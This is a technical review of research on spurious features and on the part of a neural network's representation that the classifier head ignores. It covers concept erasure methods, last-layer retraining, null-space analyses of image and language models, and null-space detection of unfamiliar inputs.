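| Directions removed | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
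|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| One, from a classifier's weights | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 100, from successive classifiers' weights | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| One, chosen by R-LACE | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Removing the direction used by an almost perfect classifier thus left enough information for another almost perfect classifier, while removing one better-chosen direction left nothing a linear classifier could use. The 100 rounds were needed because each removed a poorly chosen direction, and they lowered accuracy on professions by seven points.

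For linear regression, Ravfogel and Twiton's team proved that the best weights and the direction to remove generally differ. If X holds the representations, one per row, and y holds the labels, both centred on zero, the best weights (the filter) are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and the direction to remove (the pattern) is Xᵀy. In the two-variance example, the filter is parallel to (1, 0.25) and the pattern is parallel to (1, 1).

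Ravfogel later recalled that the work on R-LACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. INLP turned out not to be optimal for classification, because the subspace orthogonal to a classifier's direction can still contain information about the concept that the classifier detects.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used a single projection to remove the difference between the two class means of the GloVe vectors. Linear accuracy fell to 50.6%, a level INLP took 14 rounds to reach. A nonlinear network could still recover gender with 81.6% accuracy, so equal means had not made the vectors independent of gender.

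They identified another reason for the divergence besides noise cancellation. INLP's classifier on these vectors was a support vector machine, which places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. The points closest to the boundary determine its weights, and most points deeper inside each class have no influence. Two datasets with the same points near the boundary can therefore produce the same weights but have quite different class means.

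*Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the methods with the number of removed directions fixed in advance. One round of INLP left a visible part of the difference that the projection was meant to remove. Four rounds shrank it but took four times as much computation. The subspace found by R-LACE nearly contained the right direction.

None of these experiments measured the component orthogonal to the weights of a network's own head, for the label the network was trained to predict. BERT was not trained to predict gender, so nothing in its training would have aligned the mean difference between genders with a gender classifier's weights. In a network trained on sentiment, partial neural collapse could align the difference between the sentiment means more closely with the head's weights, leaving less label information in the orthogonal component. The 99.0% figure therefore shows how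 much label information an orthogonal component can contain, but it does not estimate the amount in Fan and colleagues' models.

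## Do spurious features lie in the classifier's weights or orthogonal to them?

A spurious feature can lie along the classifier's weights or orthogonal to them, depending on whether the classifier uses it. If changing the feature leaves the score the same, the resulting change in h is orthogonal to the weights. Otherwise, at least part of the change lies along the weights.

A classifier can use or ignore any feature, causal or not, so there are four cases:

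| | The classifier uses it | The classifier ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal feature | "Dull" lowers a review's score, as it should | Sarcasm reverses a review's meaning, but the score stays the same |
| Spurious feature | "Nolan" raises the score of a bad review | h records the name "Nolan", but the score stays the same |

Only the features in the right-hand column lie wholly in the orthogonal component. The spurious features that cause errors are in the left-hand column, so each lies at least partly outside that component.

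### Three classifiers for edited pairs

Fan and colleagues provide a way to work this out for edited pairs, although they used it to make a different point. Their model has edited causal features (e), unedited causal features (u) and correlated features (r). Each feature has opposite averages in the two classes and varies independently of the others within a class. They apply Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard formula for a linear classifier, which here weights each feature by its average divided by its variance.

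In the original texts all three groups of features predict the label, so all three get weight. In ideal pairs, every value of u and r appears once with each label, so their weights drop to zero. If Φₑ, Φᵤ and Φᵣ are the weights that the three groups get from the original texts, the classifiers are:

- ordinary training: (Φₑ, Φᵤ, Φᵣ)
- training on pairs: (Φₑ, 0, 0)
- the ideal classifier: (Φₑ, Φᵤ, 0)

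Fan and colleagues measure how close the first two come to the ideal by the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way:

cos θ (ordinary) = 1 / √(1 + |Φᵣ|² / (|Φₑ|² + |Φᵤ|²))

cos θ (pairs) = 1 / √(1 + |Φᵤ|² / |Φₑ|²)

Suppose Φₑ and Φᵤ both have size 1. Training on pairs then gives a cosine of 0.71, however strong the correlated features are. Ordinary training gives 0.94 if Φᵣ has size 0.5, but 0.58 if it has size 2. The pairs are therefore worth using only when Φᵣ is larger than about 1.41.

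The same weights determine what the orthogonal component contains. Suppose each group is a single entry of h. For a change in each feature, the table gives the fraction of its squared length that lies in the orthogonal component.

| Classifier | Weights (e, u, r) | Edited causal | Unedited causal | Correlated |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, weak correlated feature | (1, 1, 0.5) | 56% | 56% | 89% |
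| Ordinary, strong correlated feature | (1, 1, 2) | 83% | 83% | 33% |
| Trained on pairs | (1, 0, 0) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ideal | (1, 1, 0) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

When the correlated feature is strong, the component orthogonal to the ordinary classifier's weights contains more of the causal features than of the correlated one, which is the opposite of what a proxy for nuisance features should contain. Training on pairs puts all of the correlated feature into the component, along with all of the unedited causal feature. Even the ideal classifier leaves half of each causal feature in the component, because it uses only the sum of the two.

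### Is the proxy circular?

The orthogonal component contains all of the spurious features only once the classifier ignores them. But Fan and colleagues use this component as a proxy for those features to help train a classifier to ignore them, so the method seems to assume the result it is meant to produce.

Early in training, the penalty can even fall when it should rise. For the ordinary classifier with weights (1, 1, 2), suppose a well-made pair changes only the edited causal feature, so its representations differ by (2, 0, 0). With one shared projection, the penalty is 4 − 2²/6 = 3.33. If the network also represents the correlated feature differently in the two texts, the difference becomes (2, 0, 1). The penalty should rise, but it falls to 5 − 4²/6 = 2.33 because the new difference lies closer to the direction of the weights. With the weights (1, 0, 0) that paired training should produce,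 the same change raises the penalty from 0 to 1.

The best reply is that training on the pairs already reduces the classifier's reliance on correlated features, so the penalty only has to deal with what remains. Fan and colleagues' formula suggests that this remainder could be small. Suppose that a correlated feature averages 1 in favourable reviews and −1 in unfavourable ones, with a variance of 0.5, so that ordinary training gives it a weight of 2. In the paired data, each class contains both kinds of value, which raises the variance to about 1.5. If the network's uneven treatment of the two texts leaves class averages of 0.1 and −0.1, the weight is only about 0.07. The classifier then nearly ignores the feature, and almost all of it lies in the orthogonal component.

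Anything the two texts in a pair share cancels out of the penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't train the network to erase an unedited causal feature that the network represents identically in both texts, even though the orthogonal component contains that feature.

This reply defends the penalty well when editors change only causal features. It is weaker when a correlated feature changes along with the label, as with the extra negations that Joshi and He found in edited contradictions. Training on such pairs then leads the classifier to use the feature, which moves the feature out of the orthogonal component. The reply also doesn't support the broader claim that the component identifies correlated features, because the reply relies on comparing texts that someone has already matched.

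The same difficulty affects the argument for the IRM term, which is meant to recover the unedited causal features. Fan and colleagues motivate the term by showing that a mixture of the ordinary and paired classifiers can be closer to the ideal than either. With a correlated part of size 2, the best mixture has weights (1, 0.2, 0.4) and a cosine of 0.77 with the ideal, but it gives the correlated feature twice the weight of the unedited causal one.

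### Why classifiers use spurious features they do not need

In the Fisher analysis every feature is noisy, so a classifier gains accuracy by using all of them, including the spurious ones. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that a classifier often uses spurious features even when the causal features determine the label perfectly.

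They deliberately studied only easy tasks. In these tasks, the causal features are always enough to predict the label, and their distribution is the same in training and testing. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, has its own entry in the input, and is independent of the causal features given the label.

Their first explanation concerns the max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent approaches this classifier if a linear boundary can separate the classes. Suppose that the first entry of h is causal and the second is 1 if a review mentions Nolan and −1 if it doesn't. Most favourable reviews mention him, and the mildest of these has h = (1, 1). A few don't, and the mildest of those has h = (3, −1). Unfavourable reviews have the same values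 of h with both signs flipped.

The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly and have length 1. But (0.5, 0.5) also gives both reviews a score of 1 and has a length of only 0.71, so the max-margin classifier uses the name. It gives a score of 0 to a new, mild favourable review that does not mention Nolan, with h = (1, −1). If the training set included such a review, the max-margin weights would be (1, 0).

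The example works only if the exceptions are easier to classify than the majority. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that this is often true because a small group contains fewer hard cases. They confirmed on images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 that the weights needed to separate the classes have a larger norm when the training set is larger. They call the resulting imbalance a geometric skew.

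Let ‖w_all‖ be the length of the smallest weights that classify the whole training set with a margin of 1 using causal features alone, and ‖w_min‖ the same for the exceptions only. If the spurious feature is always 1 or −1, its weight in the max-margin classifier is at least

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖).

If the ratio is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the spurious feature can change a score by 1.6. An upper bound in the same theorem shrinks to zero as the ratio approaches 1.

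Their second explanation, statistical skew, applies even when the max-margin classifier would ignore the spurious feature. Suppose the causal feature always equals the label, 1 or −1, and the spurious feature equals it 90% of the time. Starting from zero, gradient descent first moves the weights along the average of the label times the features, which is (1, 0.8). Later steps shrink the spurious feature's relative weight, but only about as fast as 1/ln t, where t is the training time.

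To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and one with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing copies ten to one. Duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature. This happened with a simple network on digits and a deeper one on CIFAR-10.

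In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, linear heads trained on frozen representations converged so slowly that they had not reached the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. Results about that solution therefore show the direction in which training moves a head's weights, but not necessarily the weights it ends with.

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a more general version of the geometric result. They start from the max-margin classifier that uses only causal features. If the spurious features can separate the training examples closest to its boundary by label, tilting the weights slightly towards the spurious features widens the margin. Examples farther away stay outside the margin because the tilt is small. The max-margin classifier over all the features must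 therefore use the spurious ones, even though the causal ones alone give 100% accuracy. The proof assumes that the two kinds of feature occupy separate entries of a frozen representation, but not that the spurious features are two-valued or independent of the causal ones given the label.

By the same reasoning, a probe trained to detect a spurious concept will tend to use features that belong to the main task. To test the consequences, Kumar and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers could not rely on it and removing it should not have affected their accuracy. They then applied INLP, which repeatedly projects h onto the space orthogonal to a probe's weights. When the concept was correlated with the label in the probe's training data, accuracy at detecting contradictions in MultiNLI eventually fell to the level of guessing, and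 accuracy on two Twitter tasks fell below 60%. The part of h orthogonal to the probes' weights had lost causal features along with the concept.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect number words in synthetic sentences whose length was correlated with the label. They measured its reliance on length by comparing its accuracy on examples that break the correlation with that of a classifier that cannot use length. By this measure, the classifier did not rely on length at all, even with ordinary training. A correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a spurious feature lies in the weights.

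Training that favours small weights also favours features with a larger scale, because a feature that varies ten times as much as another needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the score. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* for the max-margin classifier and for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Whitening h and fitting a new head removes this preference.

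On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, whitening raised accuracy on the worst group by 13.5 percentage points. A group is a combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. On MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is the presence of negation words, whitening made no significant difference. The head still shifted to directions of lower variance, but these were apparently no less spurious. Holstege and colleagues therefore list the assumption that high-variance features are spurious as a limitation.

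### New weights on the same representation

If h contains causal features that the trained head does not use, a new head should be able to use them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network normally, discarded its head, and froze the remaining layers. They then fitted a new linear head on a smaller held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group, so that the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

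| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, inference | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxicity | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

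The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature is useful, so some drop in the averages is expected.

With two labels, the new weight vector is a multiple of the old one plus a part orthogonal to it. If the orthogonal part were zero, the new head would rank all inputs in the same order as before (or exactly reversed), and could differ only in where it placed the threshold between the labels. Any other part of these gains must come from the component of the representation orthogonal to the old weights.

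A different threshold could explain some of the gain on CelebA. Blond men make up 1% of the data, and a head that predicted "blond" more often would label more of them correctly. This explanation is less likely for Waterbirds, where a threshold that helped waterbirds on land would hurt landbirds on water.

Suppose the old weights on bird and background are (1, 1) and the ideal weights are (1, 0). The ideal weights equal 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1), so apart from rescaling the old weights, the correction lies along (1, −1), which is orthogonal to them. This direction weights the bird and the background equally but with opposite signs, so adding it strengthens the bird's contribution and cancels the background's. The orthogonal component therefore contains the information needed to correct the classifier, but that information mixes the bird with the background and is not a separate causal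 feature. Treating the whole component as a nuisance would risk discarding it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also checked that the networks had learned features of the birds. They trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst group of ordinary test images was only 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on images with grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

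In a harder test, the top half of each image showed a handwritten digit, a simple spurious feature, and the bottom half showed the causal feature. When the two always agreed in training, the network relied entirely on the digit and got every example in the worst group wrong. A new head could still recover the causal feature when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but it could not do so reliably for cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart.

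Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether methods designed to resist spurious features improve the representation or only the head. One such method, group DRO, trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. On Waterbirds, it reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After the researchers fitted new heads to both models, group DRO reached 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. Across their datasets, none of the special methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points after refitting, so most of their benefit had come from the head.

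Much of the useful information was present before training on the task. A network trained only on ImageNet, a large set of general photographs, reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with only a new head. After the network trained on Waterbirds, its representation still contained the background, which a linear classifier could identify with about 91% accuracy even on the worst group.

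In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) retrained BERT's head without group labels. They gave more weight to examples that the first head had misclassified and encouraged the new head to rely on features whose removal would change the prediction. Worst-group accuracy was 70.7% on CivilComments and 75.2% on MultiNLI, compared with 57.4% and 67.9% for ordinary training. These gains are weaker evidence about what an ordinary representation contains, because they had also trained the earlier layers to make the entries of h less correlated with one another. In their ablation on restaurant reviews rewritten in the styles of Hemingway and Shakespeare, that change alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 86.6%, and the full method reached 88.7%. They ran each experiment once.

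A new head can only use features the network has already learned. *Freeze then Train (2022)* argues that ordinary training learns the causal features well only when they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found a related limit in image classifiers that rely on texture more than shape. A standard network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time when shape and texture conflicted. Fitting a new head on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

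Retraining also needs data that distinguish causal features from spurious ones. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* varied the group balance of the data separately for the original training and the new head. The new head was generally better on the worst group only when its data were more balanced than the original training data. With equally unbalanced data, retraining brought no significant improvement on any of four benchmarks, and on MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training. The old head's weights identify the directions it left unused, but choosing which of them to add requires balanced examples.

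## What has been found inside the orthogonal component of trained networks?

Refitting a head shows that h contains useful features the old head ignored, but not what else the ignored part contains. Researchers have examined that part more directly, mostly in image classifiers, and found variation in background and style, as the proxy argument predicts. They also found content that identifies the class, in amounts that differ across networks and across classes.

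### Translating the ignored part into CLIP

Some measurements of the orthogonal component reveal little about its content. For example, *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) uses its size to flag unfamiliar inputs, and Chandrasekhar and Melnyk tested whether it predicts errors. Yadid and colleagues developed SING, a method for describing the content in words.

SING uses a singular value decomposition of W to split the h that a trained classifier computes for an image into a part in the row space of W and a part in its null space. Subtracting the null-space part gives a vector h̃ with the same logits as h.

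To compare the two vectors, SING translates both into the space of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in one shared space. A photograph of a jellyfish lies close to the text "an image of a jellyfish" there. The translator T is a linear map that Yadid and colleagues fitted separately for each classifier, so that T(h) approximates the vector CLIP gives the same image. They then compute two angles, where t is CLIP's vector for a chosen text:

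- Attribute Score: AS = ∠(T(h), t) − ∠(T(h̃), t)
- Image Score: IS = ∠(T(h), T(h̃))

AS measures the change relative to the text, which usually names the image's true class, and IS measures the overall change. If the angle to "an image of a jellyfish" rises from 74° to 78° after the removal, AS is −4°, so the removed part had been bringing the image closer to its class. If the null space contained only nuisances, removing it could produce a large IS but would leave AS for the true class near zero. AS can't be larger in size than IS, because moving a vector by some angle can't change its angle to another vector by more than that.

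To illustrate the angles, Yadid and colleagues altered one image by increasing amounts. Changes below about 3° in AS and 10° in IS were barely visible. Their online demonstration, *SING* (2026), treats an IS above 12° or an AS above 4° in either direction as substantial leakage.

### How much class content five classifiers ignore

Yadid and colleagues applied the method to five classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 10,000 feature vectors per classifier. DinoViT had the highest ratio of IS to AS, and ResNeXt101 had the lowest. A higher ratio means that the null space holds less class content relative to other content. The ranking stayed the same when they replaced CLIP with EVA02, another image-text model.

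In DinoViT, removing the null-space part usually changed AS by less than 1° for every class. In ResNet50, the changes were larger and varied much more, with porcupines and sports cars among the most affected classes. The classes that leaked most in one network did not reliably leak most in the other, so leakage does not depend only on the class.

They also compared DinoViT's representations of Arabian camel images with 30 concepts. "Desert" was the closest, and removing the null-space part of the representations barely changed their angle to it. The head may therefore use the desert as evidence for "camel". If so, the desert background lies mainly outside the null-space part, even though a proxy for correlated features should contain it.

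Yadid and colleagues changed the null-space part instead of removing it. They took features of sports cars, found the direction that would bring those features closest to "an image of a jellyfish" in CLIP, and kept only the part of that direction in the null space. They then moved each classifier's features along this part until IS reached 40°.

| Classifier | Average shift in AS towards "jellyfish" |
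|---|---:|
| DinoViT | 5.0° |
| BiT-ResNet | 9.2° |
| ResNeXt101 | 11.2° |
| ResNet50 | 12.0° |
| EfficientNet | 12.4° |

Even DinoViT's shift was above the 3° threshold, and its logits still corresponded to a sports car. The table covers only one starting class and one target.

DinoViT's advantage may partly come from its small null space, which would make it harder to steer even if its head were no better at using class content. DinoViT has 1,024 features for 1,000 classes, so its null space has at least 24 dimensions, compared with at least 1,048 for ResNet50, ResNeXt101 and BiT-ResNet, and hundreds for EfficientNet. If the direction towards "jellyfish" were random, about 2% of its squared length would lie in the null space in DinoViT and 51% in ResNet50. Comparing networks with equally large null spaces would help to separate the effect of null-space size from that of how well the head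 uses class content.

A head with fewer features than classes usually has no exact null space, so SING would have nothing to remove. This isn't a problem for these five classifiers, which all have more than 1,000 features. Yadid and colleagues mention an "approximate null space" in one check but give no rule for choosing one when no exact null space exists.

### What the CLIP translation can show

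Because T is linear, the difference between the two translated vectors is exactly the translation of the null-space part:

T(h) − T(h̃) = T(h − h̃).

The scores therefore depend on how accurately T translates the null-space part of h. Errors in translating that part change the difference between the two vectors, while errors in translating the rest of h affect both vectors equally. On 2,000 images, the average cosine between T(h) and CLIP's own vector was 0.89 (an angle of about 27°). Yadid and colleagues also checked that classifiers trained before and after translation ranked the networks similarly, and found a correlation of 0.972 between accuracies, but they used only the row-space part of h for that check.

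A null direction can also help T predict CLIP's vector without representing class content itself. T is a regression, so it may use that direction to cancel noise in another, like the second sensor in Haufe and colleagues' example. A probe trained on the null-space part alone would test more directly whether that part identifies the class.

Subtracting the whole null-space part also removes anything that all images share. Suppose this part has one entry, which averages 11 over all images and equals 12 for one photograph. Setting the entry to zero changes it by 12, although only 1 of that distinguishes the photograph from the average. Replacing the entry with its average, 11, as Xu did with the weakest directions in language models, would remove only what is specific to the photograph.

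It isn't clear that any real image would produce h̃. Yadid and colleagues illustrated their results by passing the translated vectors to UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP vectors. A generated image can look realistic even if no photograph would produce h̃, and the classifier might assign that image different logits from those of h̃. They based their measurements on the logits and CLIP vectors, not on the generated images.

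### Combining one image's logits with another's remainder

In an invertible network, every possible final vector corresponds to exactly one input, and running the layers backwards recovers that input. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used such networks to turn altered features back into images.

Their network F converts an image x into a vector with as many entries as the image. A few entries, z_s, are the logits. The classifier ignores the rest, z_n, which they call nuisance variables, so z_n is an exact null-space component. Despite this unusual design, the network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18 and 24.7% for ResNet50.

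They took the logits of image A and the remainder of image B and ran the network backwards:

x̃ = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B).

The result looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same logits as A. The same method could turn almost any handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset into any other without changing its ten logits. Results were similar on ImageNet, where all 1,000 logits stayed the same.

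Notably, the remainder determined which digit people would see. It isn't surprising that it also determines most of an image's appearance, because an invertible network keeps all the information in its input, and ten logits can't specify every stroke of a digit.

Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed in a separate test that the remainder identifies the class. They trained a small nonlinear network to recognise MNIST digits from only z_n, the supposed nuisance variables. Its error rate on test images was 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the original classifier, which used the logits.

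Good accuracy on ordinary data can't rule this out. In another test, the task was to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10, both in 100 dimensions. A classifier that measures the distance from the centre using only 99 of the coordinates can achieve perfect accuracy on ordinary points. But moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the last coordinate doesn't change the prediction. Only the distance matters for this task, so the ignored coordinate certainly contains relevant information.

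### Training class content out of the remainder

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Since an invertible network loses nothing, the information that an image contains about its label y splits into two terms:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The second term is the information about the label that the remainder adds once the logits are known. If the logits already determine the label on the training data, this term is zero, even if the remainder alone also determines it. Minimizing cross-entropy then doesn't require changing the remainder. The duplicate information becomes useful when the features behind the logits fail in a new setting, but the classifier doesn't use it.

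Jacobsen and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier, q, to predict the label from the remainder, while training the main network to make q fail:

L = CE(y, z_s) − CE(y, q(z_n)).

CE is the cross-entropy loss. The main network lowers L by improving its own predictions and worsening q's, while q is trained to improve its predictions. An additional term encourages the remainder to be independent of the logits.

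On MNIST, the error when classifying from the logits stayed about the same, at 0.38%, while the error from the remainder rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. Replacing one digit's remainder with another's now changed the handwriting style but usually not the digit. The remainder still contained a great deal of class information, since 27.7% is far below the error of about 90% expected from guessing among ten digits.

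They also proved that if the remainder contains no information about the label, then after a change of setting the logits keep all the label information that remains in the input. The proof assumes that the change adds no label information to the remainder, and that combining the remainder with the logits does not make the logits more informative. The 27.7% error shows that the trained network's remainder still contained some label information, so the network did not fully meet the proof's condition.

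To test the method in new settings, they added a shortcut to MNIST. In one version, each training image had an extra pixel whose position revealed the digit, and the test images lacked this pixel. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture during training, and the test images paired digits and textures at random. The table gives error rates on the test images.

| Network and training | Pixel removed | Textures randomised |
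|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues emphasise improvements of up to 38 and 28 points for the new method over the ResNet. With the same invertible network, the new loss lowered the error by 22 and 14 points.

The ordinary networks could ignore the shape of the digit because the shortcut was enough to predict the label. The new loss removes label information from the part of h that the classifier ignores, without distinguishing causal features from correlated ones. It therefore discourages leaving either the shape or the shortcut there, since both predict the label. If a director's name predicted praise in the training reviews, the same loss would push the name into the part of h that the classifier uses.

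Fan and colleagues' penalty has a related effect on edited pairs. If two texts with opposite labels have identical orthogonal components, no classifier can distinguish the texts from those components alone.

Training a classifier to resist small pixel changes can also make it miss changes that alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that MNIST classifiers trained this way were more likely than ordinary ones to keep their prediction when the digit itself changed. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) achieved relatively high robustness to both kinds of change by training on both at once. It also found that the earlier algorithm for generating images with changed digits often labeled them incorrectly, so people had to correct its output.

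### Do ordinary networks ignore as much?

To check that their result was not limited to invertible networks, Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted images until an ordinary ResNet-152 gave them nearly the same logits as a different image. The adjusted images still looked like the originals, which again suggests that the network ignored content that matters to people.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a more systematic method. They started with a photograph of a goose and moved it step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step, they removed the part of the change along the gradient of the loss, then made a small correction to keep a ResNet-50 confident that the image was a goose. The final image looked like the terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence. They got similar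 results for every pairing of five images from different classes.

Such images have another possible explanation. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, depending on the starting point, the same final image can be described as a goose that changed completely without affecting the prediction, or as a terrier with a tiny alteration that changed the network's prediction to goose. The second describes a familiar weakness of image classifiers and would not show that the terrier's features lie in the orthogonal component.

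The network remained confident in "goose" along the entire straight line from the goose to the final image, which supports the first description. But its confidence fell rapidly just beyond the end of that line, which fits the second. Because the method operates on pixels, it also can't show whether the terrier's features reached h or disappeared in an earlier layer. The 0.34% error when classifying from the remainder alone is stronger evidence of ignored class content, although it comes from an invertible network and simple digits.

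In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues generated images whose activations at a chosen layer matched those of a real photograph. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), images matched at deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them little better than chance. Networks can therefore be insensitive to the difference between a photograph and noise, a nuisance that no dataset of real photographs would contain.

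### Context in language models

Nicola Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) used "dark" for the 5% of a language model's unembedding directions with the smallest singular values, and found network components that could write to and read from them. A large share of a hidden vector's length can lie in these directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that some features in such directions affect the entropy of predictions, while others behave differently.

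Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, tested whether the dark directions help models use the text they are given. They asked models questions about passages containing a false statement that contradicted what the models had learned in training. In four intermediate layers, they shuffled the dark part of the hidden vectors between token positions. As a control, they shuffled the part along directions with medium singular values, chosen so that the shuffling would harm the prediction of ordinary text equally.

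Without shuffling, Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases on one dataset. Shuffling the dark part reduced this to 22%, while the control reduced it only to 81%. On factual questions without a passage, shuffling the dark part lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, while the control lowered it by 14 to 17. The effect on the passage questions was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference fell from 83% to 65%.

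Information from the passage is not a nuisance feature in this task. Later layers could still use what Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled, so low weight in the unembedding is a poor reason to treat part of an earlier layer as irrelevant.

### Background details in the part the classifier uses

Nuisance features also appear in the logits. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to reconstruct photographs from the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier. The reconstructions generally preserved colours, textures and backgrounds but lost details such as exact positions and whether the image was mirrored.

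This is compatible with Jacobsen and colleagues' finding that images that look very different can have the same logits. The generator learned which natural photographs usually go with which logits, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues' combined images could be ones no camera would produce. So the background of an ordinary photograph can be predictable from its logits even though one can change the background without changing the logits.

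Which part of h contains a nuisance also depends on which outputs count as labels. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (*What do your logits know?*, 2026) asked three vision-language models for a one-word answer to whether an image contained a certain object, such as a bicycle. They then trained probes to tell whether the image also contained a person, which the question did not mention.

The logits for "yes" and "no" gave 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. The top 66 to 82 logits, depending on the model, gave between 73% and 84%, and probes on the best hidden layer reached 93 or 94%. If "yes" and "no" are the only labels, the information about the person lies mostly in the orthogonal component, where a penalty on that component could affect it, but if every token counts as a label, much of the information lies in the decision subspace, where the penalty has no effect.

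## Does a large orthogonal component mean that an input is unfamiliar?

Researchers also use the ignored part of h to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier has to choose one of its labels for every input, even when none fits. *Position*, which criticizes most attempts to solve this problem, gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that confidently misclassifies an airplane. An OOD detector tries to catch such inputs by computing a score and rejecting anything beyond a threshold. If training inputs rarely have large orthogonal components, a large one may indicate an unfamiliar input, even though the proxy argument treats that component as irrelevant.

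### What logits cannot register

Suppose a classifier has the weight vector (1, 0), and the second entry of h lies between −5 and 5 for every training review. A new review with h = (3, 400) is clearly abnormal, but it gets a score of 3, the same as a review with h = (3, 4), so a detector that uses only the score can't tell them apart. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* illustrates this by adding noise to an image. A person would notice the noise at once, but it leaves the network's output unchanged.

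A common detector of unfamiliar inputs computes the energy score, ln Σₖ exp(lₖ), where lₖ is the logit for label k. Raising every logit by the same amount changes this score but not the softmax probabilities. However, the score doesn't change when the hidden representation moves along a direction in the null space of W, because the logits stay the same.

The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

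### NuSA: the angle between h and the weights

The null-space paper calls its method NuSA. The score is the share of h's length that lies in the row space of W:

NuSA(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖,

where P is the projection onto the row space. This is the cosine of the angle between h and that space. In the example above, it is 0.6 for (3, 4) and 0.0075 for (3, 400). The detector rejects inputs whose score is too low.

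During training, NuSA also adds λ times the score, summed over the fully connected layers, to the classification loss. As printed, this term works against the detector. Minimising the loss lowers the score of the training data, which pushes familiar inputs into the null space, but the detector treats a low score as a sign of an outlier. Subtracting the term would remove this conflict. The code may have done that, or the detector may have worked despite the term.

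The experiments used CIFAR-10, with some of its ten classes treated as known and the rest as outliers. Averaged over all 252 ways to choose five known classes, NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but lost to three that use an input's neighbours or the angles between other points as seen from the input. Classification accuracy barely changed. However, the small networks received features from a larger network that had been trained on all ten classes, so the "unknown" classes were not entirely new.

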